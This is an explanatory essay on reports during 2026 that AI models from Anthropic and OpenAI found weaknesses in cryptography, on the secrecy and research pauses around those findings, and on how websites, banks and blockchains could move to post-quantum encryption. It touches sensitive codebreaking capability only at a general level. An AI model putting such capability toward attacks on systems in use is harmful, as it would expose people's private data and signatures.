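| Does 3-SAT need exponential time? | Widely assumed | No |

The experts did fairly well. Two of the surprises, about quantum operations and 3-SAT, were the kind a cryptographer would fear, because more was possible than most people had thought. In the surprise about matrix multiplication, less was possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, but OpenAI's model proved on November 24 that it is at least 9/4.

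Seven questions are too few to estimate a failure rate for hardness assumptions, and the sample isn't random, because the companies publish the problems their models solve. But it is enough to show that expert belief about what is hard is some evidence, though weaker than a proof.

### RSA and SIKE

The history of encryption before AI is also mixed. RSA has survived since 1977, although its keys have had to become longer.

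SIKE, a post-quantum candidate, lasted a much shorter time before researchers broke it in 2022 with new mathematics and an ordinary PC. Attacks on it had not been improving gradually from year to year, so people who had been following the evaluation had little reason to expect the break.

Older encryption systems are usually safer than newer ones because people have spent more time trying to break them. But AI changes how much of that work can be done in a year. In August, researchers used AI to help weaken McEliece, which was nearly fifty years old.

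A crude rule shows the effect. If a system has survived T years of attack and you know nothing else about it, you might put its chance of surviving another t years at T / (T + t). For RSA, with 49 years behind it, the chance of surviving one more ordinary year is:

49 / (49 + 1) = 98%

If AI did ten years' worth of human research in that year, the chance would be:

49 / (49 + 10) ≈ 83%

These figures are unreliable because the rule leaves out everything mathematicians know about factoring and assumes that all research is equally likely to succeed. But RSA's long record would be much less reassuring if the next few years included as much searching as the last fifty.

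### July: a weakened AES and HAWK

The first direct evidence about AI and codebreaking came on July 28, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude's attacks on a simplified AES and on HAWK. The full AES-128 cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often practice on versions with fewer. Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* reports that Claude made the best known attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack does not work on the full cipher, so it had no practical effect on anyone's data.

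Adding ten bits to the key would more than offset an 800-fold speedup, since each bit doubles the work. Matthew Green fairly described the result as a small increment.

Claude noticed a previously unexploited mathematical property of HAWK, the candidate signature scheme, and combining it with existing methods made the secret key much easier to recover. Thomas Espitau of the security company PQShield, who has published research on HAWK, ranked the work among the year's most significant codebreaking results and thought it was exactly what NIST's process was supposed to produce. It again had no practical effect, because HAWK was still under evaluation.

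Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, told Live Science that the model's attack on HAWK had competently combined tools that were "already lying around". She thought that beating two years of human review mostly showed how thin the review was, because perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine a candidate like HAWK.

Faux's explanation makes Claude seem less brilliant, but it is no reason to think encryption is safer. If there are so few reviewers, a model can do damage without being cleverer than they are. Faux thought the interesting prospect was roughly expert-level analysis of several thousand ciphers that nobody had had time to study.

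The work was also affordable for a criminal gang, let alone a government. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on computing, while OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten mathematical results that summer at less than $2,000. The figures come from different models and prices, so they don't show that codebreaking is fifty times harder.

By August, AI had found new weaknesses in serious cryptography, though not in anything people were relying on. So by October there was already evidence that skill at mathematics had some bearing on codebreaking. It was still unclear whether AI could find such weaknesses in a system in use.

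### November: the lattice papers

Anthropic's November 30 papers on lattice cryptography came closer to systems in use. Lattice systems rely on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. They include ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, its standard for signatures. Governments and companies are adopting these as the main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves.

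*AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026) reports that Claude helped researchers find a faster way to solve some of the underlying problems. But the method needs a quantum computer and, even then, an enormous amount of computation. Anthropic emphasized that the method posed no direct threat to today's computer systems.

The 21 members of CIRG, a cryptographic review group, independently examined the work and also concluded that it was a theoretical advance that did not break NIST's standards. The regional technology chief of Tenable, a security company, told CNBC that the outside cryptographers who had reviewed the research recommended continuing with the standards.

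The papers are still bad news because designers chose lattice problems expecting them to resist quantum computers, and one of the first strong AI systems applied to these problems found a better quantum attack than any previously published. Tianyi Jiang, who runs the data-protection company AvePoint, took the papers as a sign that the mathematics behind the standards was not foolproof. *No, Anthropic didn't break encryption. Here's why cryptographers are still worried* (Page, 2026) described the work as a challenge to the foundations of post-quantum cryptography, but told readers that their data was still safe. Both judgments can be right, since a method that needs far too many computing resources to be used can still be a reason to re-examine a system's security margin.

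Hash functions have given much less cause for concern. Tenable's technology chief knew of no public evidence that AI could speed up a search for data matching a given output of SHA-256, the hash function that Bitcoin uses. He estimated that even a quantum computer making a trillion attempts a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe. It would need about 2^128 attempts instead of 2^256, which would take around 3 × 10^26 seconds at that rate. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a flaw in SHA-256 itself, but it supports the part of Drake's "bunker mode" that relies on hashes.

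### December: weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Aaronson wrote on November 25 that he was "virtually certain", based on several reliable sources, that AI companies were holding back at least one major result in codebreaking. He was much less sure what the result was, and he worried that the details had become garbled as people passed them on.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, urged some patience. Researchers would still have to check any new shortcut, and turning it into a large-scale attack would mean overcoming technical barriers. According to an earlier article by 南 that draws on the Guardian's reporting, he did not expect encryption to collapse by the end of the week, but thought organizations slow to change might be caught unprepared.

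The companies confirmed part of the rumor on December 5 in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They reported "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" but no immediate threat to the public, and said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

The December findings are the strongest evidence in the dispute that mathematical skill carries over to breaking encryption, because they concern cryptography that people use now. The July attacks were on a practice version of a cipher and a system nobody had adopted, and the November method needs a machine that nobody has.

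The discovery also has some confirmation from outside the companies. The NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. The centre said the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use, other than the post-quantum ones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Whitehouse agreed that there was no immediate threat.

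Cryptographers use "weakness" for anything from a reduction in the work an attack takes, like the one against seven-round AES, to a complete break. The companies and the government have not named the affected systems or said how large the weaknesses are, and the companies are not publishing their methods. "Not an immediate threat" means that criminals cannot use the findings today, but a bank cannot infer from it how long its present systems will last.

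RSA-2048 (RSA with 2,048-bit keys) came up repeatedly in the coverage. The Financial Times mentioned it in early December. AFP's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026) described weeks of speculation among researchers, focused on RSA, and 南 traced talk of a broken RSA-2048 to social media. 南 added on December 2 that there was no public evidence of a break. The joint statement three days later did not provide any, so a newspaper's mention of RSA-2048 should not count as confirmation.

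### What the evidence does to the October positions

According to The Information, leading cryptographers feared in mid-October that AI's progress in mathematics would turn up new flaws, and Roberts wrote in Fortune that a model might find some that experts had missed. This general worry was right. Less than two months later, two companies said their models had found such flaws. The HAWK attack, which appeared in July, had already disproved Bruce Schneier's view in June that AI was not advancing cryptography.

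Green's remark that we might lose public-key cryptography now looks reasonable if he meant some of the systems in use. The evidence doesn't support the broader reading, in which the replacements fail too. Two companies with very strong models have examined cryptography closely, and both say their findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

Govind Pimpale's larger claim, that AI might prove every public-key system breakable, has gained less support than his more modest one. The results fit the pattern he would predict, since HAWK and the lattice problems have the kind of tidy structure he distrusts and the attack on AES made little progress. But nobody has published anything like the general proof he had in mind. He also feared that AI would keep finding separate flaws in separate systems faster than people could replace them, and that claim has become much stronger because AI has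 found several flaws since July.

Aaronson was right in October that the published theorems had no direct practical use, and they still have none. In November he predicted that new algorithms would break some systems now in use. The joint statement partly supports that prediction, since it reports a weakness, though not yet a break.

Drake's forecast is still unsettled. He was right that AI could threaten cryptography in use before quantum computers did, and that the timescale was months. But he warned specifically that AI could make it possible to recover an ECDSA key in roughly a week on existing hardware, and neither company has claimed this. Their joint statement does not name ECDSA, so people who treat it as proof that Drake was right about Bitcoin are assuming that ECDSA is affected.

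Lindell's reply to Drake, which relied on decades of testing, has held up less well. Some of the cryptography that protects the internet had also passed decades of testing, despite having weaknesses all along. Elliptic curves may still be sound, but their track record is no longer enough to be sure of it.

Qureshi assumed a 5 percent chance of a discovery that would let ordinary computers work out secret keys. Someone who accepted that figure in October should now raise it, because AI has found real weaknesses in mathematics that people depend on. How much to raise it depends mostly on which systems are affected and how badly, which very few people know.

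## Whether a break would become known in time

Some of the October warnings assumed that someone could break a widely used system without anyone else finding out, an assumption that got little attention at the time. The quiet thief TBPN described could profit only while the method stayed secret, and Govind Pimpale wrote that intelligence agencies tend not to reveal which algorithms they have broken. If the assumption was right, the public might not hear of a break until the damage was done.

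Using a break often leaves no trace. A spy can record encrypted traffic and work out the key later on their own computers, without the sender or recipient noticing. A forged signature does leave evidence, because money moves or a contract appears, but the victim will probably blame a leaked key. So news of a break would most likely have to come from whoever found it.

Codebreakers have kept such secrets for a long time. When IBM designed the US government's encryption standard in the 1970s, its team knew a powerful technique now called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small differences between messages carry through a cipher. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it about 16 years later. IBM had strengthened its own cipher against the technique, but other designers had meanwhile produced ciphers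 that were vulnerable to it.

In 2026, talks about a possible break stayed secret for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had been holding them since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

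People at the companies and in government may therefore have known more in October than Yehuda Lindell could have known when he answered Drake. But VandeHei does not date the discoveries, so the summer conversations may have been only about the pace of progress.

### Scott Aaronson's "bombshells"

Hints began to reach the public in November. MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan hosted a closed-door meeting where researchers discussed work Anthropic had shared, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Before the results came out, Steve Weis of Anthropic posted a cryptic message on X, which fed rumors that the company had broken encryption.

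Aaronson wrote on November 25 that he was "virtually certain" the companies were holding back codebreaking results. He did not name his "multiple reliable sources" or say when the companies had found these "bombshells" or might publish them. He indicated that he had not yet seen details or heard directly from anyone at a company, and he told readers who wanted to know about ECDSA to look elsewhere.

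Five days later, in *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) explained what he had known. He compared the secret to a bag in which he had heard meowing. The cat stood for Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography, which the company published that day. He had also heard that the bag contained "venomous snakes and live Ebola", meaning imminent dangers to current encryption, but only through rumors he could not trace.

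Aaronson's statement is therefore weaker evidence about the December weaknesses than it seems. He had good sources for an attack that needs an enormous quantum computer, but no solid information about anything more urgent. Anyone who read his post as confirming the more urgent rumors was relying on him for something he had not claimed to know. Those rumors did turn out to have some basis. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use.

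Even the lattice paper's title did not stay secret that week. Charles Hoskinson, who had learned of Anthropic's work early, posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches, so Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it.

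DeBono's trick would not recover an attack on a cipher, because an attack is far longer and harder to guess than a title. Still, every hint about an unpublished attack leaves a rival with fewer ideas to try.

### "Melt the internet"

On November 30, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. In an internal message, he warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the report.

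After the instruction, employees could no longer ask the models about cryptography or pursue open-ended research of their own, but some of the company's cryptography work continued on a "need to know" basis. Chen was describing what a breakthrough could do, so his phrase is not evidence that OpenAI had made one. It does suggest that he thought an employee might find something dangerous just by asking a model, which is plausible when a single prompt can produce a new theorem.

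Chen compared the danger with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of the web. PHP's developers issued emergency patches on October 21, and some organizations took their sites offline as attackers tried to exploit the flaws. He thought a cryptographic break could do even more damage. One reason is that nobody can patch the mathematics, so everyone who uses a broken system has to move to a different one, and the two ends of a connection have to agree on which.

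Reports by December 6 suggested that Chen's caution may not have been OpenAI's own idea. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports the request, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

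### What the companies held back

In their joint statement of December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

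Withholding the methods follows the custom for software bugs. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and waits, often 90 days, before publishing. Anthropic had no need to wait in July because nobody was using HAWK yet. The December weaknesses are in systems people use, and publishing the methods could help attackers long before those people had moved to replacements.

The companies did not explain why they withheld the dates of their discoveries. The dates might reveal which model found the weaknesses, and so how capable a rival's model would need to be. But outsiders such as banks need the dates to judge how soon a rival could have such a model. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese AI is only 90 days behind American AI. By those estimates, a Chinese developer might have had an equally capable model by early October if the American companies made their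 discoveries in early July, or might not have one until mid-February if they made them in mid-November. Even an equally capable model might miss the weaknesses.

Safeguards that make a model refuse to attack a cipher also make it less useful to honest reviewers, unless the company has a way to tell them from criminals. In a passage that Willison quoted in July, Matthew Green welcomed a "massive new public cryptanalysis capability". By December much of that capability was private, and its owners were trying to limit who could use it.

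### What outsiders could work out

A day before the joint statement, Christopher Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the missing details left the public working from "analysis and breadcrumbs". NIST had posted one short statement, which named no algorithms and appeared to discuss only the published lattice papers. As Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet and might lose access to information about the biggest event of their careers if they spoke.

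Matthew Prince of Cloudflare posted, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal", but said he could not yet give all the details, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the official advisories. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, an elliptic curve widely used on the internet, was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

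Filippo Valsorda based his suspicion about 256-bit curves on the NSA's guidance, which listed methods that operators of classified systems should find and remove. The list is reasonable evidence, but not strong evidence. Matishak and Martin describe the methods as not approved for government use, so the agency could have wanted them removed anyway.

All four men could be right. A weakness might be a big deal to Prince and a break to Schneier's source, yet still leave enough time for the orderly upgrade that Joyce seems to have in mind. But someone who runs a payment system can't tell from their remarks whether to plan for six months or five years. A Bitcoin owner learns even less, because Bitcoin does not use P-256.

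Soghoian worried that people would respond with something like the Y2K upgrade, the worldwide repair of computer dates before the year 2000, but without its years of planning and testing. Hurried changes cost more and can take down important systems. If the weaknesses turn out to be minor, the secrecy may have caused more disruption than publication would have.

A company could reveal more without giving away its method. In spring 2026 Google found a way for a quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic curves with fewer resources. According to extrasmall0's blog post *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that its design existed, without revealing it. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps do something similar, by naming a system and proving that an attack on it needs no more than a certain amount of computation.

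Naming the vulnerable systems would help their owners plan, but it would also help attackers. The government and the companies have already revealed that weaknesses exist, which gives rivals a good reason to keep paying for a search after a thousand failures. A rival who also knew which system to attack would waste much less money. The government and the companies may reasonably think that naming the systems would help attackers more than it would help banks, especially if the banks should replace those systems anyway.

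The case for secrecy was much weaker for the lattice papers. Aaronson could not understand why Anthropic had not released its paper as soon as the rumors started, since the result posed no imminent threat. An earlier release would have put few people at risk and might have stopped some of the panic.

### How long the secret might last

Secrecy protects people only if they can replace the affected systems before somebody else finds the weaknesses or steals the findings. Recent experience is discouraging because separate groups have made the same discoveries independently. OpenAI and Anthropic each found the December weaknesses, and their models refuted the exponential time hypothesis on the same day. Two security firms, Calif and Wiz, both found the PHP flaws.

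Some invented numbers show what this means for defenders. Suppose three other groups are searching, and each has a 3 percent chance of success every month. The chance that all three are still empty-handed after seven months, at about the end of June 2027, is:

0.97^(3 × 7) ≈ 0.53

Over ten years, the low end of the NIST estimate that Pimpale cited for adopting a new encryption method, it is:

0.97^(3 × 120) ≈ 0.00002

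Under these assumptions, secrecy gives a fast organization a fair chance of moving its systems in time, but a slow one has almost no chance. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027, so they would be among the fast ones, but most banks would not. The real odds could be much better or worse, and they would probably fall over time as other groups' models improved.

Theft could end the secrecy around a break sooner. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, which would save its codebreakers from having to find a break themselves.

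### Whether the companies should have looked

Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted the case for withholding dangerous details but not for stopping the research. She argued that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry and hostile testing (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She did not think anyone could count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar ones.

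Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Such software usually relies on lattice cryptography, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting it, though her argument about research doesn't depend on that interest. Fortune disclosed her role.

The next day OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser to defend testing their models, although both had reportedly paused their cryptography research by then. They added that "American labs are not the only research labs". Reuters saw a hint of tension with the government in the statement, and citing her may have been a polite way to object to the pause.

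Graham Lovelace, who writes the newsletter *Charting Gen AI*, made the opposite case on December 3. He complained that none of the companies had stopped to ask, "Should we be doing this?" He said governments, businesses and ordinary people now had to deal with the problems the companies had found. He was also annoyed that US officials had praised the companies instead of asking why they were trying to crack secure systems.

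Lovelace is right that the companies placed a large burden on people who had no say. But the companies say they test models before release to learn what the models can do, and skipping the tests would not remove the ability. Customers might then find the weaknesses instead, and some of those customers would be criminals. His objection is stronger against building or releasing such capable models.

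Goldwasser's argument also omits the risk of theft. Even if adversaries would eventually make the same discoveries, American research could give them an attack sooner, because they could steal a finished one from a company's server. The research is worth that risk only if defenders act on its findings before attackers do.

According to Geo News, the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research, limits on what commercial users could do, and its own first look at any significant finding. It was unclear whether these would become formal rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

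Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters's sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, according to one source. If Chinese models are 90 days behind and Chinese researchers kept working, the delay would erase about two-thirds of the lead in this kind of research. The estimate is rough, and a pause in codebreaking doesn't stop a company from improving its models in other ways.

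A first look would also give the NSA a difficult choice between warning people about a weakness and secretly using it, because its job includes breaking other countries' codes. The US government has a process for making such decisions about software flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics behind encryption. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious bug in widely used encryption software, for at least two years and had exploited it. The agency denied this.

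The NSA issued a warning in December 2026, and VandeHei reports that it came sooner than the companies had expected. Only people with access to classified information can know whether the agency's own mathematicians had found the weaknesses years earlier.

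## Whether post-quantum encryption answers the warnings

On December 2, 2026, the US government responded to the weaknesses that AI companies had reported by urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Cryptographers designed post-quantum systems with quantum computers in mind, but the systems also have to resist ordinary computers. They depend on different mathematical problems from the encryption they replace, so, according to OpenAI and Anthropic, they do not share the reported weaknesses.

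### Equations with errors in them

RSA and elliptic curves both use calculations whose results eventually repeat, whether you keep multiplying a number by itself and taking the remainder or keep taking steps along a curve. Shor's quantum method exploits that repetition, so one machine could defeat both. Attacks that run on ordinary computers have also carried over from one older system to another. In the early 1990s mathematicians adapted the fastest known method for factoring large numbers to the problem in Diffie and Hellman's paper.

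ML-KEM, the NIST standard for agreeing on keys, instead hides its secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 2 and y = 5. They satisfy these equations:

3x + 5y = 31

4x + 7y = 43

Anyone who remembers school algebra can work backward to 2 and 5. Now suppose the owner adds a small random error to each total and publishes 32 and 42. The same algebra gives x = 14 and y = −2, which is nowhere near the secret. With two unknowns a snoop could simply try all the small numbers, but a real key has between 512 and 1,024 unknowns. (The connection with lattices is that the exact totals form a regular grid of points, and the published totals lie just off one of them.)

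Knowing how to factor a number doesn't help anyone remove the errors. A discovery that ruined RSA would therefore probably leave ML-KEM standing.

Nobody has proved that these noisy equations are hard to solve, however, and cryptographers have had less time to attack them. Oded Regev proposed them as a basis for encryption in 2005, and NIST published its standards in 2024. The crude survival rule that gave RSA an 83 percent chance of lasting through ten more years' worth of research gives a 21-year-old problem less:

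21 / (21 + 10) ≈ 68%

Post-quantum encryption has already faced scares. Keyfactor, which sells software for managing keys and certificates, describes an argument that seemed to threaten the quantum security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. About two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that it could not lead to an efficient attack. Anthropic's lattice papers have held up better. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company said the papers left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The two views are compatible, since NIST has to judge whether the standards are safe to install now.

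Signatures have a safer fallback than encryption does. In slides from March, Stern (2026) lists two methods for signing software, LMS and XMSS, among the NSA's approved algorithms. Both rely only on hash functions, so a flaw in lattices would not affect them. There is no equivalent method for two strangers to agree on a secret key. In 2025 NIST chose a backup for ML-KEM that uses error-correcting codes, but, as with lattices, nobody has proved that the underlying problem is hard.

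### What the government asked for

The NSA addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified and military information. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA called on operators to find out where they use cryptography, move their secure connections to TLS 1.3 (the current version of the protocol behind HTTPS), and set up post-quantum certificate authorities. The NSA then wanted them to replace certificates, update software, and decide what to do about equipment they can't upgrade. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA also suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

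A second document, for a wider audience, came from the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). They called on industry and government to upgrade "expeditiously", though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Little of the technical advice was new. Stern had expected no major revisions to the algorithm list, and the NSA (2026) had announced other post-quantum measures on October 1, five days before OpenAI's release. Keenan Skelly, who runs the security company Divergent Labs, told gHale, "What's new is the clock." Even so, the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that he was "fairly surprised" to see such a warning from the agency. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*,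 that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to hurry.

One reason to hurry is that an eavesdropper can store encrypted data now and read it later if the encryption is broken. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14412 warned that foreign actors "may already be collecting" such data, as summarized by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). By December, the NSA was saying that they were collecting it.

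Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government the same day. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* is two sentences long and contains no dates. The companies matter more than the text because they make many of the world's phones and browsers and run much of its cloud computing. They can change the encryption that billions of people use without any action by those users.

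### The deadlines

Five weeks before the call, NIST had published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which sets a schedule for retiring the older systems. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Deprecation roughly means that people may still use them at their own risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

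The executive order set earlier dates for the most important federal systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists those dates and several companies' targets. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House memo to federal agencies, excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules instead.

| Date | Who | What |
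|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Buyers of new US national security systems | Must require quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Move their own systems |
| 2029 | Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Finish moving |
| December 31, 2030 | US agencies' most important systems | New methods for agreeing on keys |
| January 1, 2031 | UK organizations with high-value data or critical systems | Finish the most important work |
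| December 31, 2031 | US agencies' most important systems | New signatures |
| After 2035 | Anyone following NIST's standards | No RSA or elliptic curves on their own |

NIST may set earlier dates. On December 3 it asked organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian notes that it promised a tighter timetable soon.

OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. They had planned to do this "several years out", but did not give the original date. If it was close to their peers' 2029 target, they have brought the work forward by about two years.

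This is better evidence of urgency than anything in the public advisories, because the two companies know what their models found. But it isn't a timetable for everyone else, because both companies are young, write much of their own software, have few 20-year-old machines, and are unusually attractive targets for spies.

Government agencies don't always meet security deadlines. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, recalls that the US government told agencies to sign their entries in the internet's address system by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal domains without signatures.

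### Changing a website

Encryption is the easier of the two jobs a website has to do. Its operator updates the server software and turns on a new method of agreeing on keys. The browser and server choose a method they both support at the start of each connection, so visitors with old browsers can still connect. A small site's hosting company may make the change without the operator noticing. Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum key agreement.

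Signatures take longer because they involve more people. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its public key, and the browser already holds the authority's own "root" key. Changing this system means:

1. The authority creates a new root key.
2. Browser makers add it to their software.
3. The authority issues new certificates, and each site installs one.
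4. Browser makers stop trusting the old root.

Hurst stresses the last step because if an attacker can forge certificates under the old root, every browser that still trusts it is in danger, including browsers that already accept the new one. The attacker can therefore still impersonate a site that moved early, until slower sites catch up and browser makers can drop the old root. Shachar Hirshberg of the security company Artemis told gHale that 95 percent of his customers' certificates still used RSA-2048 and none were post-quantum.

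### Changing a bank

A bank has many more connections than a website, and some are inside machines it didn't build. It first has to list them: its app, cash machines, links to other banks, and the hardware that stores its keys. It can leave AES alone where it already uses 256-bit keys, because the NSA still approves that version. This saves some work, since many of the bank's card systems use symmetric keys.

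Next the bank ranks what remains. Connections carrying information that must stay private for decades should come first, along with devices that will be in use for years. The bank must then ask its suppliers what they can change. Hurst suggests having a vendor demonstrate how to replace the algorithm that checks a device's software. If that would require a new circuit board, the bank should know before it signs the contract. It then tests with other banks, runs the old and new systems together for a period, and switches the old one off. A rushed bank may be tempted to shorten the testing. Soghoian warns that network changes can cause havoc, citing a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration.

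The Bank of England's warning about AI means that British banks can't base the timing of their switch to post-quantum encryption on progress in quantum hardware. PYMNTS emphasizes contingency plans and control over outside suppliers, partly because AI might also find flaws in the post-quantum standards. On December 2, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up the switch and to learn their cloud providers' plans. He still recommended a "measured approach" for most others.

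All this is slow, but customers may only have to update an app.

### Changing a blockchain

On a blockchain no manager can give the order, and the owners have to do part of the work themselves:

1. Developers choose a new signature scheme and write the code for a new kind of address.
2. The people who run the network agree to adopt it.
3. Wallet makers and exchanges add support.
4. Each holder sends their coins to a new address, approving the payment with the old key.
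5. The users decide what to do about coins that nobody has moved.

Just agreeing on a change to Bitcoin can take years. Developers proposed Taproot, a fairly uncontroversial upgrade, in January 2018, and it took effect in November 2021. Post-quantum signatures would cause more argument because they are so large. An ECDSA signature and its public key take up about 100 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA needs about 3,700. Blocks would hold far fewer payments unless users also agreed to make them bigger.

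Moving the coins takes time too. Bitcoin handles very roughly half a million payments a day. If holders needed to make 50 million transfers (an invented figure) and used half the network's capacity, the move would take 200 days. Exchanges can move their customers' coins, but holders who keep their own keys have to move their coins themselves.

Some holders have died or lost their keys and will never move their coins. Unlike a bank with dormant accounts, users then have to choose between freezing those coins, which takes property from anyone who was merely slow to move theirs, and leaving them for the first thief who can break ECDSA.

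### What a new system can't repair

Changing encryption protects only what people send afterwards. As Hurst puts it, whoever recorded today's traffic "will still have their copy".

Suppose a clinic sends records that should stay private for 20 years, and it changes its encryption at the end of 2030. The records it sent in the four years before that would still be exposed if the old encryption were broken later, and the last of them would need to stay private until the end of 2050. Switching a year earlier would protect a year's worth of records, even if the break did not come until the 2040s.

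TLS 1.3 limits the damage somewhat. With an older way of using RSA, a spy who recovered a website's long-term key could read every conversation they had recorded with that site. TLS 1.3 makes a fresh key for each connection, so the spy generally has to break each one separately. If each attack is expensive, a spy probably won't bother with most people's old shopping orders but may still go after a diplomat's messages.

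Owners can also make some stolen secrets useless by changing them. A password in last year's traffic no longer helps a thief once its owner has changed it over a safe connection, but nobody can change a medical history. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told gHale that companies should also list the algorithms they used in the past and check whether earlier thefts of encrypted data have become more serious.

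Borrowers might deny their genuine signatures on loan agreements from years ago, and upgrading a bank's website doesn't prevent this. The bank can guard against it by adding a new signature and a trusted date to its archive now, which would show that the documents existed before anyone could have forged them.

### Using old and new together

A hybrid system runs an old method and a new one side by side. Two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine both secrets into the encryption key. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to read anything.

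SIKE shows the appeal of combining post-quantum encryption with an elliptic curve. Google and Cloudflare tested the two together in 2019, so after researchers broke SIKE in 2022, anyone who had recorded the test traffic still had to break the elliptic-curve key exchange to read it.

Invented numbers show how much a hybrid might gain. Suppose the old method has a 10 percent chance of failing in the next ten years and the new one 5 percent. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is:

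0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

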